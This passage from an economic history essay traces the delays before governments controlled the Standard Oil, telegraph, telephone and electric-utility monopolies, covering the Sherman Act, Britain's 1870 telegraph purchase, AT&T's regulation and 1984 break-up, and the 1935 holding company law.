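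Falling prices do not show that customers paid a competitive price. Lloyd reported that Standard sold kerosene at 10½ cents a gallon in New York, where a few competitors survived, and at 19¾ cents in Chicago. Freight from the Cleveland refineries to Chicago cost only about 1.4 cents a gallon, too little to explain the difference. Lloyd was campaigning against the company, so his figures need some caution.

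Still, falling prices probably lengthened the delay. Most households saw only that lamp oil was getting cheaper. The people who knew Standard Oil was harming them were oil producers and rival refiners, a small group concentrated in a few states.

### Why the Sherman Act did so little at first

In 1882 the owners of Standard's companies handed their shares to a board of trustees under Rockefeller, which ran the companies as one business. Whisky, sugar and lead producers formed similar combinations, and "trust" became the general word for a very large company. More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. The railroad law of 1887 had already banned rebates, but the Sherman Act was the first federal law aimed at the monopolies themselves.

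The Act did not define its main terms, "restraint of trade" and monopolisation. Lamoreaux calls it "very vague" in the interview *Are Past Anti-Trust Approaches Appropriate Today?* (Lamoreaux and Klein, 2024). Langlois thinks the Act was never a serious attempt to control the trusts. Democrats blamed tariffs for creating trusts, and an antitrust law gave Republicans, who were about to raise tariffs, an answer. One senator called it a bill "to go to the country with", then voted for it, and only one senator voted against it. So little opposition might mean that Congress expected the law to be harmless, though it might equally mean that the law was popular.

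Whatever Congress intended, it provided no money for enforcement. The figures in Collins (2014), in *Antitrust Law*, show how few cases the Justice Department brought before Theodore Roosevelt became president:

| President | Sherman Act cases | Cases per year in office under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison (to 1893) | 7 | 2.6 |
| Cleveland (1893–97) | 8 | 2.0 |
| McKinley (1897–1901) | 3 | 0.7 |
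| Roosevelt (1901–09) | 44 | 5.9 |
| Taft (1909–13) | 66 | 16.5 |

In 1890 the Justice Department had 18 overworked lawyers in Washington. Federal attorneys elsewhere earned $200 a year plus fees that depended on their caseload, which gave them little reason to take on a long and unfamiliar case against a rich company. Standard's political spending does not explain much of the weak enforcement. The 1896 campaign fund helped elect McKinley, whose antitrust record was the weakest, but Cleveland, a Democrat, brought only two antitrust cases a year.

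The Supreme Court then made it harder to use the Sherman Act against large companies. In 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company, which had about 65 percent of the market, acquired four Philadelphia refiners with another 33 percent. The government sued to undo the purchase. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), the Court ruled that refining sugar was manufacturing and not commerce between states, so the Act did not apply.

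Lamoreaux traces this reasoning to a fear of weakening the states. Judges of the time treated state and federal authority over business as mutually exclusive, so if manufacturing came under federal power, the states would lose control of corporations they had chartered. Collins doubts that the ruling alone explains the lack of cases. The Court hinted that a complaint about the sale of sugar might have succeeded, so a determined prosecutor could have tried one.

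The Court had left the problem to the states, but Ohio had already shown how little a state could do. Its attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard's Ohio company for joining the trust, although Hanna warned him that the suit was "a great mistake" for his career. In 1892 the Ohio court ordered the company to leave the trust. Standard dissolved the trust and moved its legal home to New Jersey, which had begun to let one corporation own shares in others. In 1899 Standard Oil of New Jersey became the holding company for the entire business. The Ohio ruling changed Standard's legal form but left the same people in control, so it does not count as effective regulation.

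New Jersey earned fees from the companies it attracted. By 1899 it was home to 61 of the 121 state-chartered corporations with capital above $10 million. Any state that regulated its corporations strictly risked losing them to New Jersey.

The early rulings may have produced more companies like Standard. From 1897 the Supreme Court applied the Act to price agreements between separate firms, but firms that merged seemed safe. Between 1896 and 1904 about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux estimates that about a third of the combinations began with more than 70 percent of their markets. Langlois thinks the Act encouraged the mergers, but that the new market for industrial shares also contributed.

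### How the government won

Roosevelt became president in September 1901. Six months later his administration sued Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company that the banker J. P. Morgan and the railroad owner James J. Hill had set up to combine two competing railroads. After the sugar case, few observers expected the government to win, but in 1904 the Supreme Court ruled against the company five to four. After that, a New Jersey charter no longer protected a holding company from federal law.

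Congress had meanwhile made enforcement practical. In 1903 it set aside $500,000, more than twice the usual yearly budget of the Justice Department's central office. It gave important antitrust suits priority in the courts, with appeals directly to the Supreme Court, and created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate large companies. The bureau found that Standard had kept receiving what amounted to rebates long after 1887, and Lamoreaux says its report helped pass the Hepburn Act of 1906.

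That year the Justice Department sued Standard Oil of New Jersey and 70 related companies in Missouri. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup* describes a 15-month trial. The government filed about 12,000 pages on 40 years of the company's conduct, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). The trial court ordered Standard's dissolution in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order on 15 May 1911. Standard had six months to split into 34 companies.

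The ruling also settled how the Act applied to large firms. Under what became known as the rule of reason, a large combination was legal unless it had set out to exclude others from the trade instead of growing by "normal methods of industrial development". This removed the old worry about the states, since no state could charter a corporation to violate federal law. Lamoreaux notes that the Court did not try to measure harm to consumers. It focused on what Standard had done to its competitors, which supports her account of what Americans feared.

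### How much of the monopoly was left?

By 1911 Standard's share of refining had fallen below 70 percent. Drillers had found large new oil fields in Texas, and Texaco, Gulf and Royal Dutch Shell had entered the market. The Cato Institute essay argues that competition was already solving the problem. But Standard's share had taken three decades to fall by a little over 20 percentage points, and a company with about two-thirds of a market is still dominant.

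It is unclear whether the break-up changed anything. The same shareholders owned all the new companies, and Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The essay takes this as a sign that the remedy failed. But a study it cites tested that and several other explanations for the rise in share values, and found no support for any of them.

The essay also contains the best evidence that the break-up mattered. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, had developed thermal cracking, which more than doubled the gasoline obtained from a barrel of crude oil. Headquarters thought building it at full scale was foolhardy. The Indiana company went ahead once it was independent, and other refiners later copied or licensed the process. This single episode shows that separate managers could make different decisions even when they answered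 to the same owners.

The change in structure lasted, so 1911 is the effective date. The recognition delay was zero, the legislative delay was 11 years and the enforcement delay was 21 years.

The 1911 ruling came a generation too late for the refiners who had competed with Standard in the 1870s. Of the 58 refineries in Pittsburgh in 1867, 28 had closed by 1879, and Standard had bought or leased 29 of the other 30. Gasoline had overtaken kerosene in sales only in 1910, so the ruling came early for motorists.

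## How did the telegraph and telephone monopolies come under public control?

Britain and the United States both had powerful telegraph companies by the 1860s. Parliament voted in 1868 to buy the British companies, and the Post Office took over their wires in 1870. In the United States, Western Union absorbed its last main rivals in 1866, and no federal agency had power over its rates until 1910.

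AT&T, the parent company of the Bell telephone system in the United States, began rebuilding its lost monopoly in 1907 and came to welcome regulation. In 1910 Congress gave a commission authority over AT&T's interstate rates, but the government did not break up the company until 1984.

### Western Union and the law of 1866

Congress had an early chance to control the telegraph. In 1842 a House committee recommended paying for a trial line, partly so the government could regulate a system that others might monopolise, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. Samuel Morse received $30,000 and built a line between Baltimore and Washington. But the government declined to buy his patent, so he and his partners sold the rights piecemeal to regional companies.

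Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* counts 75 telegraph companies by 1851. Competition on the route between New York and Buffalo cut prices by more than half, but service was unreliable. A message from Boston to St. Louis could pass through five companies, and if it arrived garbled, none of them took responsibility. Companies had reason to merge, since a single network could carry messages more reliably and charge more for them. By 1866 Western Union had over 90 percent of the market.

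Congress reacted the same year. Senator John Sherman, who later gave his name to the antitrust act, wanted to help a new competitor, the National Telegraph Company, by letting it build along any post road. His brother sat on the company's board. According to Honsowetz, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, other senators objected to favouring one company. The Telegraph Act of 1866 therefore gave the same right to any company that accepted its terms, which included low rates for government telegrams and a way to set the price if the government wanted to buy the company.

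Honsowetz credits the Act with promoting competition, because companies no longer needed franchises from states and cities, some of which had granted exclusive rights. But Western Union benefited too when the Supreme Court relied on the Act in 1877 to let it into a part of Florida that the state had reserved for a local firm. Hughey (2014), reviewing a book on the company, notes that the ruling also stopped Western Union from using injunctions to protect its own exclusive contracts. Justice Stephen Field warned in dissent that the states would lose control of corporations operating within their borders. Congress had weakened local control without creating a federal body to take over.

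### Why Britain bought its telegraphs

No single company ever had a monopoly on Britain's telegraphs, though the largest, the Electric and International, owned about 60 percent of the companies' lines in 1868. In 1865 the companies jointly withdrew a flat rate of one shilling for 20 words between certain large cities. Merchants were already dissatisfied. The chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had campaigned for state ownership since 1856, according to Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907).

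In September 1865 the Postmaster General asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, whether the Post Office should run the telegraphs. In July 1866 Scudamore recommended that it should. He cited Belgium and Switzerland, where the state ran the telegraph and people used it more than in Britain. Belgians sent one telegram for every 37 letters, while the British sent one for every 121.

Meyer, who opposed state ownership, pointed out that the British wrote five times as many letters per person as the Belgians, which distorts the comparison of telegrams to letters. Belgians sent one telegram a year for every 4.25 people and Britons sent one for every 5.3, so the gap relative to population was small.

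Newspapers were the largest group in favour of the purchase. They depended on the telegraph companies for distant news and resented their control of it. *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* (1980) reproduces a count of the petitions. Of the 417 in favour, 297 came from the press, 64 from public bodies and 32 from chambers of commerce. Of the 356 against, 329 came from shareholders.

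As an alternative to government purchase, the companies offered to accept maximum prices and a limit on dividends if they were allowed to merge. They could exceed the dividend limit only by cutting prices further. Some gas and water companies already worked under such rules. Parliament could have chosen rate regulation, but both parties had committed to purchase before anyone had examined Scudamore's figures closely, and Disraeli's government wanted to make progress before the general election of 1868.

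The government ended most of the opposition to the bill by paying its opponents. Between 25 and 30 interests had petitioned against it, and the government had reached agreements with all but one by the time a parliamentary committee examined Scudamore. Nobody appeared for the opponents, so two committee members had to cross-examine the government's witnesses themselves.

### What the purchase cost

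The main companies agreed to sell for "twenty years' purchase", or twenty times their profit for the year to June 1868. For a company earning £100,000, the government would pay £2 million. It could borrow at about 3.25 percent, so the interest would be £65,000 a year, leaving £35,000 for the Treasury as long as the profit held up. Profits were growing by about 10 percent a year, which made the price look safe.

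But most of the wires ran along railway land, under leases with an average of about 24 years left. When those leases ended, the railways could have demanded higher rents or started telegraph businesses, so the government had to buy out these future rights as well. In 1869 it expected to pay the railways about £700,000, but Meyer estimates that it paid £2 million or a little more.

The estimated cost of the scheme rose from about £2.4 million in 1866 to £6.7 million in 1869, and it finally cost £10.9 million. About £7.8 million of this went to the telegraph and railway companies, £2.1 million went to extending the network, and most of the rest went to settling pension claims.

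The Post Office charged one shilling for 20 words over any distance, and traffic grew from about 6.5 million telegrams in 1869 to 26.5 million in 1879–80. Scudamore had predicted this growth well, but he had expected running costs to take 51 to 56 percent of revenue, and they averaged 92.5 percent up to 1901. In 1900–01 the system lost £237,641, and interest on the purchase added £294,860.

Meyer blames Parliament, which raised telegraph workers' pay under pressure from their unions and cut the basic charge to sixpence. The 1980 article on Scudamore also mentions the larger workforce and a very low rate for press telegrams, which benefited the newspapers that had campaigned for the purchase. The high purchase price explains less, because running costs alone used up nearly all the revenue.

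### Why Congress did not follow

American reformers introduced more than seventy bills for a government telegraph between 1866 and 1890, according to Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (2002). Some proposed buying Western Union and others competing with it, but none succeeded. Nonnenmacher attributes this to the company's lobby, which blocked almost every bill, and adds that the few regulations Congress passed either helped Western Union or went unenforced. Western Union also answered its critics in print, citing official statistics from Europe in *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems* (1869).

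The British companies and their railway allies also had influence, so lobbying cannot fully explain the difference between the two countries. Few Americans ever sent a telegram, but Scudamore found that British users were also mainly brokers, dealers in perishable goods and betting men, so the small number of customers cannot fully explain it either.

The role of newspapers was probably a more important difference. In Britain they led the attack on the telegraph companies, while in the United States Western Union was the partner of the main news organisation, the Associated Press, which supplied newspapers with telegraphic news. Critics called the two a "double-headed monopoly", and Blondheim's *Rehearsal for media regulation* describes how closely they worked together.

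Falling prices may also have reduced the pressure to regulate, as they did for kerosene. Western Union's average charge fell from $1.09 a message in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, although 30 to 40 percent of its revenue was profit. Competitors never displaced it. The financier Jay Gould built up two rival networks in the 1870s and used them to win control of Western Union in 1881. The Postal Telegraph Company, a private firm despite its name, lasted longer but held only 10 to 20 percent of the market at various times.

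In *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000), Hochfelder concludes that the campaign pressed Western Union into improving its service. He judges the British result mixed as well, because the state telegraph was cheap and accessible but ran a large deficit and held back the telephone. The Post Office's monopoly also covered telephones, so private telephone companies had to pay royalties to the Post Office.

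### Competition ends Bell's first monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and Western Union soon entered the business with patents of its own. In November 1879 the two sides agreed to divide the market, with Western Union leaving telephones to Bell and Bell staying out of telegraphy. Gould's new telegraph company was then exploring an alliance with Bell, which gave Western Union another reason to settle.

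The agreement left Bell with a monopoly until its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives then set up their own exchanges, and by 1907 they operated about half of the country's telephones. The first Bell monopoly is a censored case because competition ended it after about 15 years, before any federal regulation.

AT&T fought back by refusing to connect most independents to its long-distance lines and by targeting their suppliers. Conklin recounts in *When Western Electric Secretly Controlled Kellogg* how AT&T secretly bought the shares of Milo Kellogg, a switchboard manufacturer, while he was seriously ill. His brother-in-law sold them without the knowledge of Kellogg, who later recovered.

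Customers disliked having two networks. Suppose a town has 600 Bell subscribers and 400 subscribers to an independent company, and the two networks aren't connected. A shopkeeper who wants to reach everyone must rent two telephones. If the companies merge, one telephone reaches all 1,000 people, but the shopkeeper has no other company to switch to if the rent rises. Regulating the monopoly was meant to give customers a single network while keeping the rent down.

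### Why Vail accepted regulation

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907 and proposed this arrangement under the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". AT&T bought independent telephone companies and, in 1909, about 30 percent of Western Union's shares, enough to control it. Samuel Insull was making a similar bargain for electricity.

Vail had good reasons to prefer a commission to the alternatives. Regulators could protect AT&T's territory from new competitors, which the law did not do for ordinary companies. An antitrust suit might break the company up, and the government's victory over Standard Oil in 1911 showed that it could. Public ownership was also possible, since the campaign for a government telegraph continued until about 1920 and the Post Office ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918. In AT&T's report for 1918, Vail was still calling for a "regulated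 monopoly" of telephones and telegraphs.

Like AT&T, Postal Telegraph and the independent telephone companies lobbied for regulation, in their case because they wanted access to AT&T's lines.

### What each measure changed

State commissions mattered most to ordinary customers, because local calls made up 97 percent of the telephone business in 1900. Wisconsin put telephones under its railroad commission in 1907, and by 1913 most states had an agency with similar authority. The stronger commissions could set local rates and refuse to let a second company operate.

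The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over interstate telephone and telegraph rates, but the commission was busy with railroads and made little use of this power.

The Kingsbury Commitment was a letter that AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury sent to the attorney general on 19 December 1913 to head off government action. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* lists its three promises. AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies when the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, and let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines. In a letter to his attorney general the same day, President Wilson called it "very gratifying" that the company had volunteered.

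AT&T did give up Western Union, but the promise about buying competitors soon weakened. *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that the attorney general decided in 1914 that rival exchanges in the same town could still merge. From 1917, AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*, from the free-market Mackinac Center, argues that the whole arrangement suited Vail because connecting the independents strengthened AT&T's control. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the commission's approval, even where antitrust law would otherwise have prevented it.

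The Communications Act of 1934 moved authority over telephones and telegraphs from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which also supervised railroads, to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC also took over radio licensing. It spent several years investigating AT&T, and the company cut long-distance rates in the later 1930s after negotiating with the FCC.

Federal policy could also protect a monopoly. In the 1940s Congress exempted the telegraph business from antitrust law so that Western Union could buy Postal Telegraph, its last main rival. Time reported that winning the exemption had taken more than ten years.

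### The decree of 1956 and the break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The suit ended in 1956 with a consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. The decree required AT&T to license its patents to others and stay out of unregulated businesses, which kept it from selling computers commercially. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) counts the patent licensing among the decisions that later made room for competition in computing.

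By the time the department sued AT&T again in November 1974, regulators had begun to let competitors sell equipment and long-distance service. The department accused AT&T of using its local networks to obstruct them. A long-distance rival, for example, could reach a customer's home only through the local Bell company, which had an incentive to make the connection difficult. AT&T replied that it answered to the Federal Communications Commission, not to antitrust courts.

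The two sides settled in January 1982, during the trial, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, factories and laboratories. Its local companies became seven independent regional firms, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. The decree governed the industry until the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### Three years or 77

The delay for AT&T depends almost entirely on where the count stops:

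| End of the count | What happened | Years after 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | A federal commission gained authority over interstate rates | 3 |
| 1913 | Most states regulated telephones, and AT&T agreed to give up Western Union | 6 |
| 1934 | Congress created a commission for communications | 27 |
| 1956 | A decree limited AT&T's business and opened its patents | 49 |
| 1984 | AT&T gave up its local companies | 77 |

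The 1907 start date is less certain than it appears in the table. AT&T had only about half of the country's telephones that year, although it already had the only national long-distance network. Counting from the 1879 agreement would add 28 years to every figure, but it would also include the years when independent companies were taking AT&T's customers.

The best end date for local service is about 1913, because state commissions had legal power over the prices most customers paid. The Kingsbury letter does not justify that date, since it was a voluntary promise. It is unclear how much the commissions lowered prices, so the date is less certain than 1911 for Standard Oil. For interstate service, 1934 is the better date, because the earlier federal authority had little effect. The 1984 break-up does not mark the start of public control, because governments had already regulated the monopoly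 for decades.

| Date | British telegraph | American telegraph | American telephone, local | American telephone, interstate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 1865 | 1866 | 1907 | 1907 |
| Awareness | 1856 | 1866 | By 1907 | By 1910 |
| First law | 1868 | 1866 | By 1907 | 1910 |
| Effective | 1870 | 1910 at the earliest | About 1913 | 1934 at the earliest |
| Total delay | 5 years | At least 44 years | About 6 years | At least 27 years |

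For Britain, the dominance date is the year the companies raised prices together, nine years after merchants began to demand state ownership. For the American telegraph, 1910 is only a lower limit. The commission gained power over Western Union's rates that year, but AT&T already controlled the company and the telephone was taking over its business.

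## Why did electric companies seek regulation, and how did holding companies avoid it?

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, asked for state regulation in 1898, nine years before Theodore Vail took over AT&T and proposed a similar arrangement for telephones. He wanted protection from competitors and offered to let a public body control his prices in return. By 1915 most states had accepted this bargain and set up commissions.

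The state commissions regulated the local companies that sold electricity. During the 1920s, holding companies bought many of these local companies, and no state had authority over a business that operated in dozens of other states. Congress did not pass a law to regulate holding companies until 1935, and they fought it in court until 1946. Governments dealt with the physical dangers of electricity much sooner. New York City tore down its most dangerous wires in 1889, less than ten years after electric lamps first lit its streets.

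### New York's overhead wires

By the late 1880s, poles in Manhattan carried a tangle of telegraph, telephone and lighting wires. The wires for street lamps ran at thousands of volts, so a worn or fallen one could electrify anything it touched. In 1884 the state legislature had ordered companies to bury all the wires by November 1885, but most ignored the deadline.

In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire and died on a pole above a crowded New York street. The city tried to remove the dangerous wires, but the lighting companies got an injunction to stop it. A court lifted the injunction in December, and city crews began chopping down poles. Much of the city went back to gaslight that winter.

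Thomas Edison, whose company used buried cables and low-voltage direct current, argued that the deaths justified banning his competitors' alternating current. Gas companies encouraged fear of electricity in general. Neither campaign succeeded, and the city just had the wires put underground.

Fire insurers had acted even faster. New York's fire underwriters published wiring rules in 1881 and charged lower premiums for buildings that met them. By 1897 insurers, engineers and manufacturers had agreed on a national electrical code, which many cities and states later wrote into law.

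### Insull's bargain

Some people thought the wires showed that competition itself was the problem. In 1889 the writer Charles Baker called the wires "a crying evil and danger" and proposed a single electric company for each district, with controlled prices. Bradley quotes him in *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996), a history hostile to regulation.

Most cities preferred competition. They often gave several companies franchises for the same streets (Geddes, *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, 1992). The franchises also capped prices, but they lasted 20 to 50 years and costs kept falling, so the caps soon stopped mattering. For example, a Cleveland gas company could charge $3 per thousand cubic feet under its 1867 franchise but was charging only $2 a few years later (Troesken, *Regime Change and Corruption*, 2006).

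Insull became president of Chicago Edison in 1892, when electricity in the city cost 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. By 1897 it cost 10 cents. On 7 June 1898 he told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, that competition "frightens the investor" and makes capital expensive, according to the extracts in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*. He proposed that each territory should have a single electric company and that a public body should set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit.

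Interest rates mattered because power stations and wires were expensive compared with the income they produced. Suppose a company invests $1 million and sells 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. If investors require 8 percent, capital costs 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they accept 5 percent, it costs 1 cent. The saving of 0.6 cents is more than a sixth of the average American price in 1902, 3.36 cents.

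McDonald writes in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* that Insull's call for public control shocked his contemporaries. Most electric company executives preferred to keep dealing with city governments. They changed their minds as more towns began running their own electric systems. The number of municipal systems rose from 728 in 1900 to 1,534 in 1910, though most were in small towns.

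In 1907 a committee of the trade association, led by Insull, warned that private companies had to accept regulation or face public ownership. A three-volume study from the National Civic Federation, whose members came from business, labour and universities, reached a similar conclusion that year. McGuire and Granovetter (1999), in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, found from the original documents that the federation and utility leaders had used their personal connections and control of resources to influence the study, which was supposed to be objective.

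Wisconsin and New York created strong commissions within months. John Commons, an economist who had worked with Insull on the federation's report, drafted the Wisconsin law, and other states copied it. The commission could set rates, approve new power stations and control the sale of shares and bonds. A new company had to obtain a certificate showing that the public needed its service, which made it easy to keep competitors out. By 1915, 33 states had commissions with authority over electricity.

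Bradley thinks Insull's case contradicts itself, because a company that really could serve a city most cheaply should have been able to defeat its competitors without help from the law. This is a good reason not to take Insull's speech at face value, but competitors could cause trouble without having lower costs. Promoters once formed a dummy company to make Insull buy its franchise. The economist Gregg Jarrell found that cities often granted competing franchises without any new plant being built. Bradley takes this as evidence that competition did not duplicate equipment, but some of these franchises may have been obtained only so that an existing company would buy them.

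### Capture or contract?

Economists have two main explanations for why electric companies supported state commissions. The capture explanation is that the companies wanted a regulator they could control, which would keep out competitors and allow higher prices. The contract explanation is that they wanted a reliable long-term agreement to protect investments they could not move.

A hypothetical power station shows why that protection mattered. It needs $130,000 a year, of which $50,000 covers running costs and $80,000 repays investors. Before building the station, the company can refuse any offer below $130,000. Once the station exists, the company is better off running it for anything above $50,000 than closing it. City officials can therefore force prices down, or demand bribes, until the investors have lost almost all of their $80,000. Economists call that $80,000 a quasi-rent.

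Lyon and Wilson mention many stories of cities threatening to admit a competitor unless the existing electric company paid a bribe. From about 1900, some states also let cities set prices without a company's consent once its franchise expired.

Both explanations predict that companies would support state regulation and that prices might rise under it. They disagree about investment:

| | Capture | Contract |
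|---|---|---|
| States that should act first | Those where competition keeps prices low | Those where companies have the most to lose to city governments |
| Prices | Higher | Possibly higher, to pay for new plant |
| Borrowing costs | Lower, because a monopoly is safer | Lower, because investments are safer |
| New generating capacity | Less | More |

Capture should reduce investment because customers buy less electricity at a higher price, so the company needs fewer power stations.

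Jarrell made the best-known case for the capture theory in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978). He compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with states that did so later. Before regulation, the early group had prices about 45 percent lower, profits about 30 percent lower and output per person about 25 percent higher, after he allowed for differences in cost and demand. If states had regulated to protect customers from monopolies, those with the highest prices should have acted first.

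According to Geddes, Jarrell also found that prices rose about 25 percent and profits about 40 percent in the early states after they adopted regulation. But the average national price fell from 2.48 cents to 1.97 cents between 1912 and 1917. Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as a slower fall in prices, which fits the national figures better. Even a slower fall does not prove that regulation kept prices higher, because states that started with unusually low prices might have moved closer to the average without a commission.

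Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, tested Insull's argument about capital using data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919. They found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs, but only slightly. They also found higher output in regulated states, which is evidence against regulatory capture. Taggart, in *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing*, studied 1912 to 1979 and found that regulation affected how companies raised money most clearly in the commissions' early years.

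Two studies used hazard rates to examine which states created commissions sooner. Knittel found that states with capacity shortages and few electrified homes acted early, and took this as a sign that regulation responded partly to household customers and to failings in city regulation. A company serving many towns had to bargain with each of them, and a state commission replaced those negotiations with a single one.

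In *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, Neufeld (2008) found that states with more generating capacity per person adopted regulation earlier. This supports the contract explanation, because companies with more generating equipment had more to lose. A state with many factories could have a lot of capacity per person and still need more, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Knittel's finding about shortages.

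In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Giberson likes Neufeld's explanation but raises two problems with it. A state could have protected several competing companies from city governments, so the need for protection does not explain why it gave each a monopoly. It is also unclear what stopped the state from exploiting the companies itself. Lyon and Wilson offer a partial answer to the second problem. A state commission regulated many companies, so treating one unfairly could frighten investors away from all of them.

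Lyon and Wilson tested the two explanations most directly, and found that investment slowed under state regulation. They used census figures, collected every five years, to calculate how fast private companies in each state added generating capacity. They allowed for urban growth, manufacturing, how much capacity companies already had, and how heavily they used it.

Capacity grew by an average of about 117 percent every five years without state regulation, and by about 51 percentage points less with it. The estimated effect was largest in fast-growing states. On these estimates, the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity by 1937 without state regulation. The figure was 2 percent for New Hampshire and 195 percent for California.

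The California estimate is hard to believe, since it implies nearly three times as much capacity. It also adds up the estimated effect over many years, which magnifies any error. In a simpler analysis that ignored lasting differences between states, the effect of regulation was too small to distinguish from zero. But none of the main results showed the increase in investment that the contract explanation predicts.

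The evidence on what regulation did therefore leans towards capture, though the findings on output conflict. Neufeld's explanation of why companies wanted regulation is still plausible, because they could have sought it from the state to escape corrupt city governments and then used it to keep prices up. Troesken concludes that Chicago's gas companies lobbied for a state commission to avoid the city's stricter control. The city had ordered them to cut the price of gas from 80 cents to as low as 68 cents, but customers still paid 80 cents in 1916, three years after Illinois created the commission.

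### How to control $64 million with $125,000

States regulated the prices of local electric companies but not who owned them. A holding company could buy enough voting shares to control a local company, then sell its own bonds and shares to the public to cover most of the cost. Another holding company could then buy control of the first in the same way.

Suppose that every company in a chain raises half its money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and carry no vote, and a quarter from voting shares. Control requires just over half of the voting shares:

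| Company | Total assets | Voting shares | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local electric company | $64 million | $16 million | $8 million |
| Holding company | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Top holding company | $1 million | $250,000 | $125,000 |

Each level of holding company divides the cost of control by eight. With three levels, someone with $125,000 controls power stations and wires worth $64 million, or 512 times as much.

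The same structure magnifies profits and losses. Suppose the bonds pay 5 percent, the preferred shares pay 6 percent, and each company pays out whatever is left to its voting shareholders. The only outside income is what the local company earns on its $64 million.

| Return on voting shares | Local company earns 7 percent | Its earnings fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Local electric company | 12% | 5% |
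| Holding company | 32% | 4% |
| Top holding company | 112% | 0% |

If earnings fall by 35 percent, the local company can still pay all the interest on its bonds, but the middle company cannot. This helps explain why many holding companies failed in the Depression while local electric companies suffered less than companies in almost any other industry.

Holding companies had sources of profit besides dividends. They often owned engineering, construction and management firms and made their local companies hire them. If one of these firms added $1 million to the bill for a new power station, the holding company collected the money at once. A commission that allowed a 7 percent return on the cost of the station would then let the local company charge its customers an extra $70,000 a year. A holding company could also buy a plant and record it in the accounts at more than it had paid, which would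 raise customers' bills in the same way.

State commissions had little chance of stopping this. Thirty-nine states together spent less than $5 million regulating all utilities in 1926. A company could spend more on a single rate case than the commission's annual budget, then recover the expense from its customers. A few states, including Wisconsin and Massachusetts, began to reject inflated charges in the late 1920s, but they could not control firms in other states. By the early 1930s, nearly 15 percent of electricity crossed state borders, and the Constitution barred states from regulating that share. The Wabash ruling had created the same gap in railroad regulation in 1886.

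In 1929 holding companies controlled over 82 percent of the electricity generated by private companies, and the three largest controlled over 45 percent.

### Congress breaks up the holding companies

In February 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate gas and electric holding companies. The inquiry took seven years and produced 101 volumes. The FTC acknowledged that holding companies had helped raise capital and spread new technology, but it found excessive fees, inflated asset values and manipulated share prices. It concluded that these practices had kept prices too high and harmed many investors.

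The practices could harm both customers and investors, although Bradley objects that high prices should have benefited investors. Most investors did not control the companies. The people at the top of the chain profited from an inflated construction bill whether or not a commission allowed it. Customers paid for the bill if the commission allowed it, and the local company's outside shareholders bore much of the cost if it refused.

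Middle West Utilities, Insull's largest holding company, collapsed in April 1932, which turned an obscure accounting problem into a national scandal. Insull left for Europe, and a Chicago jury acquitted him of fraud in 1934 after his return. In 1932 the fifteen largest groups still controlled two-thirds of the private electric industry, although Bradley argues that the market was already eliminating the weakest holding companies.

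Franklin Roosevelt had complained about holding companies as governor of New York. In 1935, as president, he backed a bill from Senator Burton Wheeler and Representative Sam Rayburn that would have abolished most of them. Opponents called this provision the "death sentence". The companies flooded Congress with letters and telegrams opposing it, and a Senate investigation led by Hugo Black found that many of the telegrams had been sent in the names of people who had never agreed to them. The House rejected the death sentence, and the final law contained a milder version.

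The Public Utility Holding Company Act required companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and bonds. It banned loans between companies in the same group and restricted their contracts with one another. From 1938 the SEC could limit each holding company to a single connected system, with some exceptions. A companion law gave the Federal Power Commission authority over wholesale electricity sales between states.

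Most of the large holding companies refused to register and challenged the Act in court. The Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in March 1938, in a case against Electric Bond and Share, one of the three biggest groups. The companies then registered but kept fighting the break-ups, which the Court upheld in two decisions in 1946.

Between 1938 and 1955 the number of registered holding companies fell from 214 to 25, and the number of gas and electric companies they controlled fell from 922 to 171. Bradley thinks the Act also prevented useful mergers between neighbouring systems. The economist Alfred Kahn judged that the SEC had done a necessary job well, though he accepted that voluntary cooperation between the separated companies often achieved less than a full merger would have. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

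### Dates for electricity

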